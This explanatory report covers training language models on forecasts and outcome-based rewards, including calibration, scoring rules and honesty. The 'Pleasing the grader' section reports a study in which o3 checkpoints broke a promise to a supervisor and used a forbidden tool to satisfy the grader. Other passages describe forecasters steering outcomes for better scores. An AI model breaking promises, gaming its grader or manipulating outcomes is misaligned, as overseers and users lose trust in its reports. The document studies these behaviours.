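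Practice with forecasts might help a model handle both uncertainty about events and uncertainty about its own knowledge. In each case, the model has to weigh incomplete evidence and choose a probability that matches how often it is right with evidence like that. Open-ended forecasts combine the two. A model asked to name Ukraine's next prime minister may be unsure both what parliament will do and whether it remembers the candidates correctly.

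But forecasts and other questions offer different clues about how confident to be. A forecaster can look at how often similar events have happened and how strong the news reports are. To judge whether a remembered name is right, a model needs some sign of how reliable its memory is, and to judge a math answer, it needs to notice a doubtful step. Forecasts also rarely deserve 99% confidence, while many everyday answers do, so a model trained only on forecasts could become too cautious on easy questions, such as what the capital of France is.

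Calibration doesn't always transfer, even between closely related tasks. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, training on yes-or-no forecasts hardly improved open-ended forecasts. When people were trained in calibration, the training carried over only partly from one kind of question to another.

### From the news to exam questions

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on three sets of questions that aren't about future events. SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, such as who won the Jerlov Award. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains very hard science questions. They compared the model with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, and supplied no news articles or other documents.

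Calibration improved on all three tests. The training questions were all forecasts, so this is good evidence that some of the calibration carried over. Chandak and colleagues also reported fewer hallucinations (made-up facts) on SimpleQA in an earlier version of their work. To make use of the improved confidence, they suggest replacing an answer with "I do not know" whenever the model gives it less than a 10% chance of being correct.

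The gains in consistency mentioned earlier, which came from forecasts of events up to 2028, were largest for combining two events. If a model gives a 30% chance to a ceasefire and a 40% chance to a ceasefire followed by elections, it has made a mistake whatever happens. Errors of this kind fell by 75% on one measure and 42% on another, but across all ten kinds of check the improvement was only 15% and 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures.)

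### Training on questions with known answers

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR, the method from the previous section that rewards only what Chandak and colleagues call the Brier score. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and states its confidence. Like OpenForecaster, it learns through GRPO without the division by the spread.

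In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, in which the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model therefore practiced recognizing when it lacked the information it needed.

The paper compared RLCR with several alternatives. One was the same model trained only for accuracy. Another added a second, equally large model that had learned to predict whether the first one's answers were right. A third trained the model for accuracy first, then trained only its analysis and confidence. The table shows results on HotpotQA and on six other tests, which cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and two kinds of math. The AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than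 a wrong one.

| Version | Correct, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | Correct, other tests | ECE, other tests | AUC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy first, then confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
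| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, it halved the untrained model's calibration error, while training for accuracy alone made that error worse. For example, all three models gave the wrong winner of the Jerlov Award. The untrained model's confidence in its answer was 95% and the accuracy-trained model's was 100%, but the RLCR model's was only 25%.

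Still, RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on the other tests as on HotpotQA. On some of those tests, when Damani and colleagues asked the model the same question repeatedly, it gave different answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%.

Calibration learned from math carried over less. After RLCR training on 15,000 math problems, calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on math tests. On five tests in other subjects, it fell from 0.45 to 0.25, and the AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.60. The HotpotQA training may have transferred better because missing information is a problem in more subjects than algebra errors are.

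Math training could also teach the model a bad habit that carried over to other subjects. One version first learned to imitate analyses written by a stronger model and then had RLCR training. It was the best calibrated version on the other subjects, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model. Damani and colleagues found that it often worked out the right answer but then entered an unrelated number. Telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

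The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on the other tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the accuracy-trained model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39.

### Is the model just less confident?

As with people, training may have produced these results simply by lowering the models' confidence on every question, which would improve calibration on almost any hard test.

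OpenAI's older models show how large this effect can be. The data company Scale AI measured their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 50 points smaller for o3 than for o1. Lower confidence accounts for 38 of those points and better accuracy for the other 12. The figures don't show whether o3 was better than o1 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

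The AUC can show whether a model has learned which answers to doubt or has only become more cautious, because lowering its confidence in every answer by the same formula leaves their order unchanged. Researchers can also include easy questions, on which a model that has learned what to doubt should stay confident. A third check is to fit a correction formula to the untrained model's answers in the training subject and apply it to the new subjects. If the formula works as well there as training does, the model has probably learned little more than general caution.

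RLCR passes the first check. Its AUC on the other tests was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the untrained model, so it learned something about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Its confidence scores also covered the whole range, while almost all of the accuracy-trained model's scores were between 90% and 100%.

The model that learned accuracy first and confidence afterward shows why the AUC is needed. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.08, but its AUC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its Brier score was 0.24, about what it would have got by giving the same answers with 62% confidence each time (0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236).

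RLCR does much worse on the second check. On CommonsenseQA, an easy test, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.00, and RLCR raised it to 0.30. The RLCR model got 91% of the questions right, so it can't have been overconfident by more than 9 points on average, and most of the error must be underconfidence.

The calibration errors also give a rough estimate of average confidence on the easiest and hardest tests, assuming all the errors on each test ran in the same direction.

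| Version | Correct, SimpleQA | Estimated confidence, SimpleQA | Correct, CommonsenseQA | Estimated confidence, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 89% |
| RLCR | 12.1% | 46% | 91.3% | 61% |

The untrained model was very confident on both tests. The RLCR model's accuracy was 79 points higher on the easy test than on the hard one, but its confidence was only about 15 points higher. That is about 2 points of confidence for every 10 points of accuracy, similar to the 3 points that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in the people they had trained. Much of RLCR's improvement in unfamiliar subjects therefore seems to come from moving confidence toward the middle of the scale, which helps on hard tests and hurts on easy ones.

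General caution could explain more of OpenForecaster's transfer. Chandak and colleagues report calibration and accuracy on their three tests but not the AUC. SimpleQA is also so hard for small models that any large cut in confidence would look like better calibration. OpenForecaster's training raised the AUC only slightly on Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no forecasts, so it would be surprising if it improved discrimination much more on science exams.

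### Forecasts or known answers?

News articles provide a steady supply of forecasting questions whose answers the model can't have memorized. OpenForecaster's main training set cost only about $2,200 to produce. Future events also stay uncertain however capable models become, whereas a better model may answer nearly every question in an older test correctly, leaving little uncertainty to train on.

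Questions with known answers give a cleaner signal than forecasts, because luck doesn't decide whether the solution to a math problem is correct. Damani and colleagues kept only math problems with numerical answers so that a program could check them almost without error. They could also control how much the model knew by removing paragraphs from the text it was given, which isn't possible with future events. But a model may have already seen published questions and their answers, and would then be practicing on answers it remembers.

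The existing results don't show which source is better, because the two studies used different tests and mostly different models. But Damani and colleagues also applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, the model OpenForecaster is built on. Qwen3-8B's calibration error on the tests outside HotpotQA fell from 0.28 to 0.17, and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. This is stronger evidence of transfer than OpenForecaster's, because it shows better discrimination as well as better calibration.

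A fair comparison would be to train one copy of Qwen3-8B on forecasts, another on the same number of questions with known answers, and a third on a mixture of the two, then test all three on subjects absent from their training. The forecasting copy's calibration on new forecasts would also need checking, because *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated.

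### Long answers and longer tasks

Neither study tested answers several paragraphs long or agents that carry out tasks. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

A page of medical advice might make 20 separate claims, and a reader given one probability for the whole page can't tell which claims to check. That probability is also hard to estimate. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A model could be perfectly calibrated on single claims and still be badly overconfident about the page.

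Agents have a similar problem with long sequences of steps, but multiplying the chances of each step succeeding wouldn't work for them, because an agent may repair a mistake or make one that ruins everything afterward. In some ways, agent tasks would be easier to train on than long answers. For example, an agent could state its confidence that its program will pass a set of hidden tests, and running them would give a clear result within minutes.

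### How often current models guess

The best current models vary enormously in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, defines the *hallucination rate* as

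incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, even though it answered only 20% of the questions incorrectly.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46. It must therefore have got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 69% (22 of the 32% it didn't get right). By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong, which gave it a better net score of 54.

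Some companies have reduced guessing quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder. These figures come from an earlier version of the test, which included some easier questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the October ones. They also don't show what the companies changed, or whether training on forecasts contributed.

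A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, and a high one doesn't prove that it is poorly calibrated. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model with a 60% chance on every question would therefore maximize its expected score by answering them all. It would get 40% wrong and decline none, so its hallucination rate would be 100%, even if it correctly reported 60% confidence each time.

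Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes much of the guessing to tests that don't penalize wrong answers, because such tests give developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. Its own test penalizes wrong answers, but it scores only the decision to answer or decline. Measuring calibration would also require each model to estimate the probability that its answer is right.

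## Does a reward for accurate forecasts also reward honesty?

A reward for accurate forecasts encourages a model to report its actual probability, as long as the forecast can't influence the event and whoever records the outcome gets it right. This incentive disappears if only the best forecaster wins a prize. Even under ideal conditions, the reward applies only to the stated forecast, not to what the model does next.

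### The argument for yes

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models state their confidence, concludes that the Brier score directly gives a model an incentive to report honestly.

The score also depends on what happens rather than on anyone's opinion of the answer. Suppose a client hopes that a merger will go through, and a model treats it as 70% likely. A human rater might prefer an answer of 95%, but giving that answer would worsen the model's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.2725.

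### Calibration is not honesty

Suppose a model assesses 100 drug trials, of which 30 will succeed. From the early data, it can correctly estimate a 50% chance of success for 50 of them and a 10% chance for the other 50. If it reports 30% for every trial, it is perfectly calibrated, but it withholds the difference between the two groups.

A developer who rewarded only low calibration error would give this model no reason to report the two separate probabilities instead of saying 30% every time. Rewarding a low Brier score would give it a reason, because the separate probabilities score 0.17 and saying 30% every time scores 0.21.

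A forecaster can be honest but badly calibrated. Someone who says 90% and means it is honest even if such events happen only 75% of the time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term *faithful calibration* for a match between a model's words and its own confidence, rather than its accuracy.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal estimate of its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this estimate and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, so the internal estimates were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the confidence they originally stated.

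### Does the model act on what it says?

A model could learn to give probabilities that score well and still base its decisions on something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then ask it in a separate conversation what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, knowing its decision as well should not help predict who is ill.

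A model might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then order another test for 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 (45%) and 12 of the other 60 (20%) have the disease, the 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the model's choice of whom to test contains information that its forecasts left out.

A model that gave random probabilities and took random actions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked that its actions shifted in a consistent direction as its stated probability rose. In four medical settings, they found that models' decisions revealed more than their stated probabilities, but the difference was small for the strongest models.

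Smolin and Wilder (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of the inferred number, especially for the strongest models.

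*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, found that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty is severe. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues with a similar result.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as consistent. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimated a separate cutoff for each type of decision. A model that always takes more risks when an event is more likely would do well on that test even if it took far too many risks overall. When they instead used the cutoff implied by the instructions, the most capable models remained predictable, but weaker ones became much less so.

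These studies examined general-purpose models, so they don't show whether training on outcomes makes a model's actions more consistent with its stated forecasts. A developer could reward both by scoring the model's forecasts on some questions and its decisions, made under stated payoffs, on others.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The usual argument for proper scores assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy listed this assumption in 1956.

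Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. It can be self-fulfilling, like a forecast of a shortage that makes people stock up, or self-negating, like a forecast of a traffic jam that makes drivers stay home. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review with the same main title, distinguish two ways a forecaster can reduce its errors. Learning means understanding the world better, and steering means pushing the world toward what it predicted.

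Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI publishes a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

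A forecast of probability *p* is accurate if the events given that forecast happen with frequency *f*(*p*) = *p*, which is true at 10%, 60% and 90%. Writing *f* for *f*(*p*), the expected Brier score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), where lower is better.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterward | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
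| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which is false because the true chance is 94.6%. That forecast also makes a run more than nine times as likely as a forecast of 10% would. The AI scores better by making the outcome more certain, because near-certain events are easier to forecast.

The AI's record would not reveal this, because about 95% of the runs it predicted with certainty would happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true ones.

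Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast almost accurate, but they make errors matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is almost accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes adding audits.

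A better remedy is to update the forecaster as if its forecasts didn't affect the outcomes. Suppose the newspaper's AI starts at 50% and always sets its next forecast to the frequency of bank runs that followed the last one. Its forecasts go from 50% to 47.6% to 44.6% and settle at 10%. The AI isn't rewarded for changing the frequency, so it has no reason to try. But if it starts at 70%, its forecasts rise to 90%. The forecasts end up accurate either way, and the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms settles on stable predictions like these.

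Using past events avoids the problem during training, because no forecast can change an election that is already over. The risk returns if a developer trains a model on live forecasts that people read and act on.

Another remedy is to have two models forecast the same event and reward each one by its score minus the other's. If one of them makes the world more predictable, both scores improve and the difference stays the same. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that this kind of zero-sum competition removes the incentive to steer a decision-maker's choice of action. In a toy experiment, a model also stopped steering sooner under this competition than it did when the reward for steering was removed.

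### When only the winner gets a prize

Competition has the opposite effect if the prize depends on rank instead of the difference in scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other says 90%. If the first forecaster honestly says 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Saying 91% would raise their chance of winning to 80%, by their own estimate, because they would then win if the event happens.

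People exploit this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to forecast college basketball games. He explained that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot be strictly the best strategy in a contest where the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. They propose a lottery in which better scores give a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, for example, each one's chance could be 50% plus half of their own score minus half of the other's, where a score is 1 minus the squared error. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning if they say 80% and a 49.4% chance if they say 95%.

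The worse forecaster will often win such a lottery. If each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most, the best forecaster is almost certain to get it, but only with many independent events. *WOMAC* (2025) objects that these lotteries add more luck to contests that already depend on noisy outcomes.

Without the division by the spread, GRPO rewards the size of the difference in scores rather than first place. But developers also unintentionally create a contest when they test many models and release the one with the best score. Like the gambler in the earlier example who bet on one party winning the election, the top model may have been overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky bet can't decide the result.

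### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A model's reward depends on the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. As in the earlier example, if the resolver gets a random 2% of questions wrong, events with a 99% chance are recorded as happening only 97% of the time, so a model gets the best expected score by forecasting 97%.

Caution is especially valuable under the logarithmic score, because one wrongly recorded outcome can bring a confident forecaster a large penalty. Paleka and colleagues calculate the best limits on forecasts for someone who knows the true chances, if these are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly, the lower limit is 2η/(1 + 2η) and the upper limit is 1 minus that figure. The limits are 3.8% and 96.2% for an error rate of 2%, and 9.1% and 90.9% for a rate of 5%.

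Random errors are fairly harmless, because someone who knows the error rate can convert the 97% back to 99%. Systematic errors are more serious. For example, a resolver might count a ceasefire as soon as a government announces one, even if the fighting continues. A model trained on its decisions would learn to forecast announcements but call them ceasefires, so it would be rewarded for agreeing with the resolver even when the resolver is wrong.

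Such disputes are common enough to matter. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly had mistaken or controversial resolutions. Developers can reduce the problem by having a second resolver check outcomes and by excluding questions whose wording allows two answers.

### When the answer leaks, or comes early

Developers usually train and test forecasting models on past events, which creates other ways to score well without forecasting. OpenForecaster's training questions often contained their own answers, for example. Paleka and colleagues describe subtler leaks:

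- A search engine may rank old pages using later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.
- A model may know about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when told that it was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. Paleka and colleagues caution that it might have guessed.
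- The wording of a question can give away the answer. They trained a small 2021 model on one set of four-choice questions generated from news articles. It then got up to 80% right on later questions without reading any news, although guessing would get 25%.

If a leak has effectively shown a model the answer, a forecast of 99% may be an honest report of its confidence. But rewarding such forecasts teaches the model to be confident for reasons that won't exist when it forecasts real future events, and its written reasoning may present a remembered answer as a prediction. Developers can limit leaks by using a fixed archive of dated news and by leaving a gap of several months between the model's cutoff date and the questions.

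Training only on questions that have already resolved can also bias a model's forecasts. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions about whether various events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. After one year, about five questions have resolved, all of them "yes", and the other 95 are still open. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn to give probabilities near 100%, although the true ten-year chance is about 40%.

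Paleka and colleagues found this problem in real test sets. In one, at least 3.8% of the questions, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, had resolved early. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

That rule excludes most long-term questions, so models will be rewarded mainly for forecasts of events a few weeks or months away. Any honesty in their forecasts about 2040 would have to carry over from these short-term forecasts, and nobody can check yet whether it does.

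### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for what its grader rewards rather than what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse.

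Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on the grader's apparent preferences. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

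The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the study didn't test forecasting. A model can sometimes pass a programming test by cheating, but it can't make a forecast correct by changing the result of a past election. So the study doesn't show that training on outcomes would make a model dishonest.

Good scores can't show whether a model is honest. If the scoring rule is proper and the outcomes are recorded correctly, a model whose only goal is a high score will give the same forecasts as one whose goal is to tell the truth. The two may behave differently when nobody will score the answer, when the resolver has a known weakness, or when a published forecast could affect the outcome. Researchers could test for this by teaching one copy of a model that the grader rewards bold forecasts and users want calibrated ones, teaching another copy the reverse,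 and checking whether the stated probabilities differ.

Rewards based on outcomes are still harder to exploit than rewards based on human ratings. A rater who likes confident answers may reward overconfidence on every question, including those the rater can't check. A model can exploit an outcome-based reward only when the process has a specific flaw, such as a leaked answer or a careless resolver, and developers can look for these flaws and fix them.

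### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors are visible before any question resolves. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, at least one forecast is wrong. Someone could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a *Dutch book*.

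Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks of this kind and measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. One check tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. For example, a model that gives a ceasefire a 50% chance, and elections a 60% chance if there is a ceasefire, should give both together a 30% chance, not 45%.

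Models that did better on this check also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of over 0.9 in some comparisons. Results on other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and testers can use these checks now.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found inconsistent forecasts across 15 models. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. A trader could have exploited these inconsistencies for a guaranteed profit that averaged 0.2% of the money staked and was at least 1% on six occasions. The errors were small but too large to be due to rounding alone.

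Training a model to pass such checks may not make it more accurate or honest. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until they agree. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted but not on others, and it became no more accurate.

A dishonest forecaster can also be consistent. A model that treats one party as 70% likely to win could answer every related question as if the chance were 50%, and comparing those answers would not reveal the dishonesty. But if it then accepted bets that make sense only at 70%, a tester could catch the mismatch without waiting for the election.
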